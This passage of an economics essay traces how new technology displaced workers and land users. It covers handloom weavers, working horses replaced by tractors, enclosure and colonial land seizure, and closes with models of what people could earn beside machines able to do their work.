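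The parishes' answers describe a lack of jobs, which counts against some historians' view that women left paid work because they preferred to stay at home. The comparison has weaknesses, because the surveys' questions differed and a fast-growing population was also competing for farm work. Still, several parishes brought up the loss of spinning without being asked, more than 60 years after the first machines.

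### Good years for handloom weavers

The same machines made weavers richer. Yarn and weaving are complements, since each yard of cloth needs a certain amount of both. When yarn became cheap, so did cloth, and customers bought more of it. Weavers still had to make every additional yard at home on handlooms, because no machine could yet weave well.

In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and looms were cheap, so large numbers of people entered the trade, including many former spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson collected the main figures for cotton. Earnings are per week in old pence (12 to a shilling, 240 to a pound).

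| Year | Handloom weavers | Weaver's earnings | Factory worker's earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – | none in large factories |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 121 | few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | about 120 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 124 | 14,150 |
| early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 (1830) | – | at least 100,000 (1833) |

The favorable phase for weavers was shorter than a long working life. It lasted about 20 years if it ended when their pay began to fall, around 1800, or about 35 years if it ended when they stopped earning more than factory workers, in 1815.

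Handloom weaving also replaced only a small part of the work that hand spinners had lost. Cotton gained about 130,000 handloom weavers between 1788 and 1820, while machine spinning destroyed the work of some 700,000 people. Many of those spinners had worked part-time, so the loss in hours was smaller than the loss in jobs. But the new weaving jobs were concentrated around the cotton districts, mostly in Lancashire.

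### The power loom

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the weavers' fall mainly on the power loom, which did the weavers' own job rather than the step before it. Their explanation is convincing for the years after 1820. By the mid-1820s, one power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms, and a boy could tend two power looms. At that rate, the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could do the work of up to 750,000 handlooms, three times the number still in use. British imports of raw cotton had grown more than elevenfold in 40 years, but machines did most of the additional weaving.

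The earlier part of the fall is harder to explain this way. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, and in 1813 there was only about one for every 90 handloom weavers. Yet average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815 while factory pay held steady, so weavers must already have lost a lot. Overcrowding is probably a large part of the reason. Machine spinning had created high wages for weavers, which drew in so many people that those wages began to disappear even before the power loom spread. The number of weavers rose by 70 percent between 1788 and 1806, and it kept rising for another 14 years as their pay fell.

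By 1820, weavers' real earnings had fallen to about a quarter of their peak. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a week's pay bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825, using an average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers who testified were asking for help and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline. Weavers were also working much harder, and in the 1830s might spend 14 to 16 hours a day at the loom, six days a week.

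Hundreds of thousands of people stayed in handloom weaving anyway. Some hated the idea of factory work, where an overseer set the hours, and held on to their independence even when mills paid more. But weavers also had few other ways to make a living. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers, and factory owners preferred to hire women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Enclosure had also left less common land to fall back on.

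Handloom weaving shrank quickly only after the 1830s. The statistician George Wood estimated that about 43,000 cotton weavers still worked by hand in 1850, and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. Hand weaving lasted about half a century after power looms arrived in factories, and for most of that time it survived because weavers accepted less and less money.

### Did other workers gain?

The weavers' losses would have been a small part of a larger gain if displaced workers had found better jobs elsewhere, or if cheap cloth had made everyone else much better off. Economic historians disagree about how much British workers gained, and their estimates depend on which wages and prices they use. Acemoglu and Johnson compare the main estimates for the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833.

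| Estimate | Rise, 1770–1833 |
|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues' wages, Allen's prices | 8% |
| Kelly and colleagues' wages, Clark's prices | 13% |
| Feinstein's wages | 21% |
| Clark's wages | 40% |

Kelly and colleagues start from farm wages and adjust for population changes in each county. Charles Feinstein and Clark use wages from more of the economy. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index, which is close to Feinstein's but includes some of Clark's corrections.

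The estimates differ less than they seem, since even a 40 percent rise over 63 years is only about 0.5 percent a year, and 8 percent is about 0.1 percent a year. All sides also agree that wages grew little at first. In Clark's series they stayed almost flat until well into the 1810s, and in Feinstein's and Allen's until the middle or late 1820s. There is wide agreement that wages rose steadily from the mid- or late 1830s.

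Wages also don't measure living conditions. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 7,095 people shared 33 toilets. Disease in the industrial towns may have worsened until the 1850s, so a worker who moved there for slightly higher pay could easily have ended up worse off.

Machines may not be the only reason wages stagnated. War with France and bad harvests made food expensive, and Britain's population nearly doubled between 1801 and 1851. Without industry, that much population growth would have lowered wages, by about a fifth in the earlier example of a farming region. Wages instead stayed level, which was a considerable achievement and partly due to industry.

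It did little to help the people whose work had disappeared. Someone who started handloom weaving at 20 in 1800, when the pay was still excellent, was in their late fifties when British wages began to rise steadily.

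## Why did working horses disappear when human workers did not?

Like handloom weavers, working horses gained from new machines before other machines replaced them, but the horses' boom lasted much longer. Railways and farm machinery raised the demand for horses through most of the 19th century, and then cars, trucks and tractors replaced nearly all of them in about 50 years.

### Railways and the demand for horses

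Where a railway ran beside a road, horses lost their work quickly. In early 1830, 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester. Three years later, with trains running, only one still ran, according to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), a history of Victorian transport. Doncaster, a town where coaches changed horses, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845.

But trains ran only between stations. Horses did nearly all the work of carrying passengers and freight to and from them, and of moving the growing traffic inside towns.

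| Horses in British transport | 1851 | 1901 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling freight | 161,000 | 702,000 | 832,000 |
| Pulling paying passengers | 103,000 | 464,000 | – |

The total more than quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses also got more expensive. One railway company paid 23 percent more for the same type of horse in 1872 than it had five years earlier.

Farm machinery also increased demand for horses, since they pulled the new mowers and harvesters. Evans (1951) reports in *Horses on Farms Today* that farms in England and Wales gained about 110,000 horses between 1881 and 1910, even though farmers were cultivating less land. In the United States, the number of horses and mules rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910, according to The Victorian Web.

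Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. The 1901 figure probably covers all of Britain, because the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War* gives a British total of a little over 3 million for that year, including racehorses and ponies.

Horses disappeared from towns first. In 1911, 77 percent of the vehicles entering the City of London were horse-drawn, and by about 1949 fewer than 1 percent were. American towns and mines had 3.45 million horses in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). On American farms, the number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Farms in England and Wales had nearly a million working horses in 1910, 549,000 in 1939 and 289,000 in 1950.

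### The land that fed them

An American farm horse ate the crops from about three acres (1.2 hectares) a year. Feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, the peak year. From 1880 to 1920, it took up about 27 percent of harvested American cropland. Farm animals also used about 80 million acres of pasture.

By 1960 horses and mules needed only 5 million acres of cropland, which freed 88 million acres, nearly three times the area of England. Farmers used that land to grow food and fiber for people, and gave most of the pasture to dairy cows and beef cattle. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra output almost certainly pushed down farm prices and added to farmers' troubles between the world wars.

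Farms in England and Wales had 260,000 fewer working horses in 1950 than in 1939. At three acres per horse, that freed about 780,000 acres. Evans notes that this was roughly as much farmland as the country lost to non-farm uses in the same years.

### Why tractors took decades to spread

American farmers could buy gasoline tractors in the 1900s, but most of them still had no tractor in 1940.

| United States | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
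|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor | 4% | 14% | 23% | 47% | 72% (1959) |
| Tractors' share of farm pulling power | 11% | 40% | 65% | 88% | 97% |

Manuelli and Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that farmers weren't slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers can rent any input and always choose the cheapest mix, so only prices and machine quality can delay the switch. Quality-adjusted tractor prices fell steeply until the mid-1920s and then changed little. Farm wages stayed flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more human labor than tractors did for the same work, so higher wages made horses more expensive to use relative to tractors.

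Manuelli and Seshadri fitted their model to the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so the real test is how well it matches the years in between. It tracks the spread of tractors closely but is less accurate for horses, whose numbers fell more slowly after 1940 than it predicts.

Manuelli and Seshadri then held one factor at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, their model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and with tractor quality fixed, the shortfall is much larger. So although they stress wages, their results suggest that better tractors mattered more.

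Olmstead and Rhode focus more on the farms. The first tractors were huge and couldn't work between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an economist's essay, quotes a 1915 sales booklet from the tractor maker International Harvester: "Some horses will always have to be kept." The first tractor that could cultivate row crops went on sale in 1924, and rubber tires, which made tractors useful for hauling, followed in 1932. Most farms couldn't do without horses until the early 1940s.

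Many farms were also too small to keep a tractor busy, so some farmers rented more land or plowed for their neighbors. In Olmstead and Rhode's statistical analysis, the growth of farms explains only about 8 percent of the spread of tractors from 1920 to 1960, and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explain another 22 percent. Most of the rest is associated with the passage of time, which would include better machines and wider knowledge of them.

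The two studies disagree about how much the falling price of horses mattered. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and Olmstead and Rhode argue that this kept horses competitive for longer. It may have delayed tractors most in the South, where horse prices fell as northern farms and cities got rid of their animals. Dealers in California shipped horses they had taken in trade for tractors to southern buyers. Manuelli and Seshadri find that holding horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes their results, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. That seems right about the purchase price, but tractors also made feed cheaper, and feed was a yearly cost.

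### When owners stopped breeding

Owners rarely had to get rid of their horses, because they could stop replacing them. Let v be the yearly value of a horse's work after paying the driver, u the yearly cost of its feed, stable and care, c the cost of raising a foal to working age, and n the number of years it then works. Ignoring interest and resale, an owner keeps a grown horse if

v > u

but breeds another only if

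v > u + c/n

The second condition is harder to meet, so breeding stops while the existing horses are still worth keeping.

Evans found that a horse on farms in the English Midlands cost £24 to £26 a year to keep around 1949, so u can be £25. The other numbers in this example are invented. If raising a foal costs £60 and the horse works for ten years, breeding pays only if v is above £31 (£25 plus a tenth of £60). Doing the same work by tractor costs £90 a year for the machine and £15 for the driver. With the horse, the driver takes longer and costs £60, so the farmer gains £45 a year from the horse's work (£105 minus £60).

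| | Cost of the work by tractor | Driver's pay with the horse | Value of the horse's work | Owner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | £105 | £60 | £45 | keep and breed |
| Wages rise by a third | £110 | £80 | £30 | keep, don't breed |
| The tractor also gets £10 cheaper | £100 | £80 | £20 | get rid of the horse |

The horse works as well in the last row as in the first. Cheaper feed helps, but perhaps not enough for the owner to breed a replacement. If it cuts upkeep to £18 and the cost of raising a foal to £45, the owner keeps the horse after all, but a new one would have to earn £22.50 a year to be worth breeding. The real price of hay fell by about half between 1910 and 1930, but the costs of the stable and the farmer's time didn't fall in the same way. A horse may have a comparative advantage in one job, meaning it is relatively better at that job than at another, but that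 doesn't help if the job pays less than the horse's upkeep.

American breeders quickly cut back when raising horses became less profitable. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q". When this ratio fell by 10 percent and stayed down, the number of foals relative to all horses fell by about 7 to 9 percent. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed studs typically fell by more than two thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Relatively few went to slaughter at first. Of the 314,000 animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected meat plants took 6 percent.

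By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the pulling power added in most years, though they still supplied most of the power in use. Anyone judging horses' prospects by the number at work would have noticed the change a decade or two late.

### Leontief's and Clark's comparison

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief expected people's role in production to shrink as that of horses had. In a 1982 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that computers were starting to replace the nervous system, as earlier machines had replaced muscle.

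He also warned against taking comfort from productivity figures. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that the harvest per horse rose while tractors were replacing horses, simply because there were fewer horses. The harvested area on American farms stayed roughly constant from 1910 to 1960, so the acreage per horse rose about ninefold as horse numbers fell from their peak. Output per worker can likewise rise because there are fewer workers, even while their work is losing value.

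Clark writes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed, let alone for raising a new generation. In Malthusian terms, the horse's wage had fallen below subsistence, so the population shrank.

Leontief's forecast has done badly so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has mostly been much lower since. This record is only partly reassuring, because in 1900 horses had also survived 70 years of railways, and their number was still growing because steam engines did only some of their work. *Learning more from horse employment history* makes this point, which seems to be the best argument for taking the comparison between horses and workers seriously.

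### People can do other work

Working horses were useful mostly for pulling and carrying, and engines came to do both more cheaply almost everywhere. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors had also replaced about 1.7 million farm workers by 1960, but people can change jobs, and many of these workers could find town jobs that no horse could do.

Clark writes that machines had not matched people at handling objects in cluttered places or dealing with other people. In a reply to Leontief excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee also stress that people are a deeply social species. Clark adds that families in rich countries began to have fewer children, which kept workers scarce.

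These replies depend on what machines can do, because they concern what people's work is worth to a buyer. In 2006, Clark gave driving as an example of human skill, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Clark didn't expect such skills to protect workers permanently. *Learning more from horse employment history* and *You are not a horse*, an essay critical of the comparison, agree that if a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker and costs less, employers will use only the machine. They differ on how much weight to give that "if", which *You are not a horse* says is "doing all the work".

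### People can claim income without working

One argument is that people, unlike horses, are also customers. This combines the idea that people buy things with the idea that some buyers want a human waiter or nurse, a preference that makes human work more valuable. Horses have benefited from a similar preference. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, almost all kept for recreation. That total was only a fifth of the farm population at its peak, although more equines lived on farms in 1999 than in 1960.

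The other idea is that businesses need workers to earn wages so that workers can buy things. This is weak protection for workers, because people who lose their only income can buy little, and businesses can sell instead to anyone with money, including landlords, shareholders and governments.

Property protects people better, although it doesn't make them more productive. When a horse's work was no longer worth its feed, the farmer could give the three acres that had fed it to cows, because the farmer owned the land. A horse that owned those acres could have lived on them without working. People who own enough land or shares can also live without working, but most people own little. In Clark's figures for Britain in 2003, the richest tenth held about 45 percent of all wealth and the poorer half held about 11 percent.

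Votes also give people a claim on income, since voters can choose governments that tax owners and pay pensions or benefits. Those governments can also restrict machines, which keeps up the price of human work by denying buyers the cheaper option. Horses had to rely on human sympathizers. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors in the 1920s but changed little. Hansard (1951), the record of the British Parliament, reports that a member warned that horses would soon be almost as scarce as hansom cabs and asked the agriculture minister to act. The minister replied that the ministry had just finished a film about the work a horse could do on a farm.

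## Who kept the land when a newer economy wanted it?

People in a newer economy usually want an older one's land because they can earn more from it, so a sheep farmer could outbid the people already living in a valley. Who receives the money depends on the residents' legal claim to the land. If they own the valley, they can lease or sell it and grow richer. If they rent it, the higher payment goes to their landlord. If no court accepts that they have any claim, newcomers may pay them nothing.

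### Why foragers rarely held land as owners

Foragers had rights to land, but most were hard to enforce against outsiders. Bowles and Choi (2019) write in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* that any member of a group could usually hunt and gather anywhere in its territory, outsiders could sometimes do so with permission, and people shared large catches. Game moves around and wild plants are scattered, so nobody could easily mark them off as private.

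The size of the territory was another obstacle. An earlier version of the work, Bowles and Choi's *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution* (2016), cites an estimate that one hectare of wheat in early farming Europe could supply more than two thirds of the calories for a family of five. At that yield, about 1.5 hectares would feed the family, and a square field of that size has a boundary of about 500 meters. Recent foragers in one sample used 60 square kilometers per family of five. A square that big has a boundary of 31 kilometers, far too long for a family to watch.

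Bowles and Choi use game theory to show why clear boundaries matter. Suppose two people who each defend what they hold meet over something worth v, and the loser of a fight suffers a cost c. If μ is the chance that they disagree about whose it is, the two of them together can expect

v − μc

If food is worth 10 and a fight over it does 20 worth of harm, two people who treat it as private property keep an average of 9 between them when they disagree about who owns it one time in twenty, and nothing when they disagree half the time. Two people who share it get the full 10. So private property makes little sense for wild food, where claims are often unclear. But sharing discourages farming. Two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, tried growing rice, but gave up after other members of the group harvested it and felt obliged to share it with everyone.

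Nobody can adopt private property alone, because it works only if enough neighbors respect it. Bowles and Choi think this is why farming began independently in perhaps a dozen places at most, although foragers everywhere knew that plants grow from seeds. In some places, property probably came before farming. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, fishing families seem to have owned their nets and stores before they grew crops. But ownership left few traces before writing, so for most places the order is a guess.

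Farm wealth was easier to own within a group, but it also attracted raiders. Rowthorn and Seabright (2010), in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, point out that foragers under attack could disappear into the forest, while farmers would lose their houses and stored food. In their model, two groups divide their labor among hunting, farming and warfare (both raiding and defense). In one example, if only one group adopts a small improvement in farming, it gains 2.51 units and its neighbor loses 2.87. If both adopt it, each loses 0.36, because the extra work of guarding and raiding outweighs the extra food. Each group still does better by adopting it, whatever the other does.

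Fortification is the best evidence of such burdens. People at Jericho cut a ditch thirty feet deep into rock without metal tools. A group that can defend itself can usually attack too, though the ditch doesn't show that early farmers attacked foragers. Bowles and Choi think that larger populations, and later states, eventually gave farmers a decisive military advantage.

### When taking land pays

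To enclose land is to turn shared land into private land from which an owner can exclude others. Baker and Conning (2023), in *A Model of Enclosures*, work out when somebody will do it. In simplified notation, enclosing a hectare is profitable if

r_e − c − τ r_c > 0

Here r_e is the rent the land earns once enclosed, c is now the cost of enclosing it, and r_c is the part of the earlier users' income that came from the land. The share of r_c that the encloser must pay the earlier users is τ, between 0 and 1. This share depends on law and on how well the users can resist.

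In an invented valley where τ is 0, people grow 100 sacks of grain a year on common land and keep all of it. Someone then fences the whole valley, at a yearly cost of 10 sacks, and hires the same people. As in the earlier examples, a third of output goes to land and the rest to labor.

| Output after enclosure | Workers' wages | Owner's rent, less fencing | Change for the workers | Change for the whole valley |
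|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 23 | −33 | −10 |
| 120 | 80 | 30 | −20 | +10 |
| 150 | 100 | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| 180 | 120 | 50 | +20 | +70 |

In the first row, enclosure makes the valley poorer, yet the owner gains 23 sacks. An owner who had to make up the workers' lost income would not enclose the valley in that case, but would in the second row and still gain 10 sacks. Without compensation, the workers gain only if output rises by more than half. So output can rise after a change of ownership without the earlier users gaining, and rent can rise even when output doesn't.

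Compensation can also prevent useful changes. Baker and Conning find that if anyone may use the commons, people crowd onto them to keep their place, and owners must pay high wages to draw them away. Enclosers who also must pay full compensation may then leave land unenclosed even where enclosing it would raise output.

Everybody in the invented valley starts with the same rights, but people in farming societies rarely did. By the time of the first states, about 5,000 years ago, elites controlled access to land, according to *The economics of early inequality*. Suppose a farm rents for £50 a year and a sheep farmer offers £80. An owner who works the farm can accept or refuse. A tenant who pays £50 must find another £30 a year or leave when the lease ends. A neighbor who has always grazed a cow there after the harvest loses the grazing, and gets no compensation unless the law treats that custom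 as a right.

### Land without a recognized owner in Australia

Britain began to colonize Australia in 1788 without making a treaty with the people who lived there, nearly all of them foragers. In 1835 a settler named John Batman tried to buy about 600,000 acres (240,000 hectares) around what is now Melbourne from local leaders with blankets, tools and a yearly payment. The leaders probably did not understand the deal as a sale. The colony's governor declared it void, arguing that the land belonged to the Crown and Aboriginal people had no right to sell it.

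Meanwhile, colonists were driving sheep onto land far outside the official limits of settlement. Legally, these squatters had no title either, but they had wool to sell and influence with the government, and in the 1840s they obtained leases. Australia's High Court did not recognize until 1992 that Aboriginal people could hold title under their own customs.

Governments also used land law to control the supply of workers. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, whose ideas shaped British colonial policy, wanted colonies to charge a "sufficient price" for land so that laborers couldn't quickly become independent farmers. In South Australia and New Zealand, pressure from squatters kept the price lower than he wanted, Baker and Conning report, but the colonies still displaced native peoples.

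### American allotment after 1887

Tribes in the United States had a stronger legal position because treaties recognized their reservations. Some had farmed for centuries, so settlers were displacing farmers as well as foragers. But the Dawes Act of 1887 broke up many reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres (65 hectares) for the head of a family. Its supporters believed private property would turn Native Americans into farmers like their white neighbors. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. It treated the leftover land as "surplus" and opened it to settlers.

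Tribal land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Most of the loss was surplus land. The Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* uses a 1935 report to divide this surplus into about 38 million acres that tribes ceded and 22 million that the government opened to homesteaders. Individual owners lost much of the remaining roughly 30 million acres after they received full title, some by selling and others to swindlers.

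The government sold some of the surplus land and paid the tribes, but simply opened other land to settlement, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a page from FEMA, the US disaster agency. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation reports that on many reservations officials classed the most productive land as surplus.

*Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship* (2022) describes several ways the government gave out tribal land in Oklahoma. From 1889, settlers raced for plots in land runs. In 1901 a lottery decided who could choose first among 160-acre claims, and in 1906 the government sold some land by sealed bids. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued over land in the 1901 lottery because a treaty required three quarters of the tribes' adult men to approve any cession. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override the treaty.

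White settlers without title did much better. Acts of the 1830s and 1840s recognized squatters' claims and the improvements they had made, while the compensation due to displaced Native Americans was, in Baker and Conning's words, "effectively zero". That is a little too strong for the allotment period, when some tribes were paid, though they had little say over the price because they couldn't refuse to sell.

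### Who gained from English enclosure?

English enclosure moved land from one kind of farming to another, largely within the law. In an open-field village, farmers owned or rented scattered strips in a few large fields. Many villagers could also graze animals after the harvest, cut turf for fuel or dig clay on the common. Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering 6.8 million acres (2.8 million hectares), or just over a fifth of England, according to UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land*.

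An enclosure act usually needed the consent of people who held three quarters or four fifths of the land by value. Using the land awards from 510 acts, Kumon (2021) calculated in *Wealth Inequality in Pre-industrial Rural England* that between 33 and 45 percent of those with land rights were enough to reach four fifths. In most of the areas studied, 40 to 50 percent of households had no land rights, so perhaps a fifth to a quarter of all households could decide for the whole village.

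Commissioners then divided the land according to legal rights, and most historians think they did so honestly. The outcome depended on which rights the law recognized. In Barton-upon-Humber, the couple who owned the tithe, a claim to a tenth of the harvest, received land in exchange for it. People who had used the common only by custom often received nothing. Kumon thinks such uses were generally worth little. That may be true on average, but losing free fuel would have hurt a landless household more than the average suggests.

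Under the English parliamentary enclosures, small owners received land but had to pay for surveys, lawyers, roads and fences. These cost at least £12 an acre on average, so a farmer with 20 acres owed £240 at once, almost five times a year's income. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, suggest that many who couldn't borrow had to sell. After Barton was enclosed, three families owned 63 percent of its land.

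Heldring and colleagues also estimated how enclosure affected harvests. Parishes with little to gain may never have applied, so simply comparing enclosed and open parishes can mislead. The researchers instead relied on differences in how strictly committees of local members of Parliament checked the paperwork, comparing parishes whose neighbors' petitions usually passed with those whose neighbors' petitions often failed.

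By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent around 1830. It also raised the Gini coefficient of land values by 22 points. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. The average parish was already at 0.74.

The 45 percent gain applies only to parishes for which the committee's strictness made the difference. Heldring and colleagues estimate an average gain of about 10 or 11 percent across all parishes, which is 75 to 78 percent lower. Robert Allen compared parishes directly and found a gain of less than 2 percent. Rents rose by about a quarter, which implies a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent if land's share of income was 30 percent. The average gain was therefore probably real but modest. In the invented valley, a gain of that size would leave uncompensated workers worse off.

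According to Kumon's figures, English villages with commons were already very unequal before enclosure. Enclosure therefore mostly widened an existing divide rather than creating a landless class.

### Sheep in the Scottish Highlands

Enclosure acts at least required a public hearing of claims. In the Highland Clearances, from the late 18th to the mid-19th century, landlords could remove people just by ending their tenancies. Sheep farmers could pay much more rent than the tenants who grew oats and kept cattle in the valleys. Between 1807 and 1821 the managers of the Sutherland estate removed thousands of people from inland valleys and let the land to sheep farmers. They offered the former tenants small plots on the coast, where the soil was often poor and families had to fish or find other work.

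Many Highlanders believed that a clan gained a right to its land by living there for generations, but the courts recognized only the landlord's title. The landlord received the extra rent, and the tenants' resistance did little more than delay some evictions.

In 1884 Parliament gave many small tenants the vote, and the Highlands soon elected members who campaigned for them. An act of 1886 protected these tenants from eviction as long as they paid their rent, and set up a commission to fix fair rents. The act came too late for most of the people displaced by sheep farming, and it returned very little of the land.

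### Did disease and migration do most of the work?

Some people disappeared from the land because of disease rather than seizure. Smallpox broke out around Sydney in 1789, a year after the colonists arrived, and may have killed half the Aboriginal people there. Epidemics also killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, many of whom had never seen a settler. In such places, disease probably reduced the Indigenous population more than violence did.

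But deaths transfer land to strangers only if the survivors can't keep it. After the plague struck England in the 14th century, serfdom declined and many peasants gained inheritable rights to their fields. Survivors in Australia could not keep their land because armed colonists, backed by a government, wanted it. The American losses after 1887 are even harder to blame on disease, since most of that land changed hands through statutes, sales and land offices.

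Migration is harder to classify. A villager who left because the common was gone and one who left for a better job look the same in a census. Heldring and colleagues find that more people left enclosed parishes, and that these migrants were more likely than others to go to industrial areas. They seem to have gone there mostly because enclosed parishes lay closer to those areas. They were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing. The evidence is consistent with some displacement, but it only partly supports Karl Marx's claim that enclosure drove villagers into the factories.

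Secure rights can also encourage people to leave. Farmers on Mexico's communal land once had to keep working their plots to keep their claim. In the 1990s the government gave them certificates of ownership, which let families send someone away to work without losing the land. Baker and Conning cite a study which found that households with certificates became 28 percent more likely to have a member who had migrated.

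### Farmers who could change the law

Farmers in rich countries have often had enough political power to protect their income even as industry outgrew farming. Britain's old duties on imported grain largely benefited landowners. The European Union still spends roughly a third of its budget on farm policy, although few of its workers still farm. Hansen and Prescott estimate that American subsidies have also held up the price of farmland.

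This support helps landowners more reliably than it helps farmers. A payment for each hectare lets farmers bid more for land, and competition among them raises the rent. A tenant may end up passing most of the subsidy on to a landlord who does not farm.

Land reform in East Asia turned tenants into owners. After the Second World War, Japan's government bought about a third of the country's farmland from landlords and sold it to the people who worked it. South Korea and Taiwan carried out similar reforms by the mid-1950s. American occupiers pushed the reform through in Japan, and all three governments acted partly because they feared that poor farmers would turn to communism.

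Breaking up large holdings can also make farming less efficient, and Heldring and colleagues note that studies of land reforms elsewhere have found both losses and gains. In East Asia farm output grew quickly, partly because of better seed, fertilizer and irrigation. When South Korean farmers began moving to the cities in large numbers, many owned land they could sell. The former landlords had received bonds or fixed payments for their land, and in Japan and South Korea inflation soon wiped out most of the value of that compensation.

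## Would people still be worth hiring beside machines that can do the same work?

Villagers who lost their land in England or the Scottish Highlands could still look for paid work, because farms, fisheries and factories needed people. In a machine economy, an employer could use a machine for almost any job. Suppose for now that land and energy are plentiful, so that only the value of people's work matters. Economists who make that assumption still disagree about what an employer would pay a person.

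### Comparative advantage

The usual argument that people would still find work rests on comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse than a machine at every job is relatively better at some jobs than at others. For example, a person might be worse than a machine at both writing reports and answering phone calls, but less far behind at one than at the other.

| Output per hour | Reports | Calls |
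|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 20 | 20 |

The machine is 20 times as productive as a person at writing reports but only 5 times as productive at answering calls. If the person spends an hour on calls instead of reports, they write one fewer report and answer four more calls. The machine can then answer three fewer calls and use the time to write three more reports. Together they write two more reports and answer one more call than before. An exchange like this is possible whenever the ratios differ, so there is always something to gain from using the person.

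The wage people can earn may still fall as machines get cheaper. Suppose there are more calls than people can handle, so machines answer calls as well as write reports. If an hour of machine time rents for $50, a report or a call costs $2.50, and a person who answers four calls an hour can earn at most $10. If the rent falls to $5, the person can earn at most $1. Calls are still the person's best job, and the gain from trade, measured in reports and calls, is as large as before. But an employer who also has to pay for a desk, training and mistakes might not hire anyone even at $1 an hour.

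Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that trade theory doesn't require both sides to specialize, so machines wouldn't necessarily leave whole occupations to humans. When one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price, as the machines' costs do here.

Comparative advantage does give people a minimum standard of living, because anyone who could still work alone can do at least as well by trading. In the example, a person can swap four answered calls for four reports, instead of spending an hour writing one. But very few people could make a decent living entirely by themselves, so this minimum is low.

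### A thousand times as many machines

The wage also depends on how many machines there are and how well they substitute for people. Take an economy that makes one good with labor, L, and machines, M:

Y = (½ M^a + ½ L^a)^(1/a)

This is a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − a). M and L both start at 1, and machines and workers each receive half of the income. Under competition, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, ½ (Y/L)^(1−a). We now multiply the machines by 1,000 and keep the number of workers the same.

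| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labor share | Earnings of each machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 99.9% | 0.000004 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 32 times | 50% | 0.03 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 16 times | 3% | 0.5 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500 times | unchanged | 0.1% | unchanged |

At an elasticity of 0.5, workers receive 99.9 percent of the income, but machines depend so heavily on workers that output can never more than double, however many machines there are. At an elasticity of 2, the labor share falls to 3 percent, yet workers earn four times as much as they do at 0.5. With perfect substitutes, a worker always adds exactly as much output as one machine, so the wage doesn't change.

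Wages can therefore rise even as labor's share of output shrinks toward zero. The share falls whenever output grows faster than total pay, and workers can get much richer while that happens, though the owners of machines get richer faster.

The last column shows that at an elasticity of 0.5, each machine ends up earning four millionths of what it earned at first, so nobody would build that many unless machines had become almost free. The example also adds more machines but leaves out the most important part of automation, which is that machines become able to do new tasks.

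### Machines that take over one job at a time

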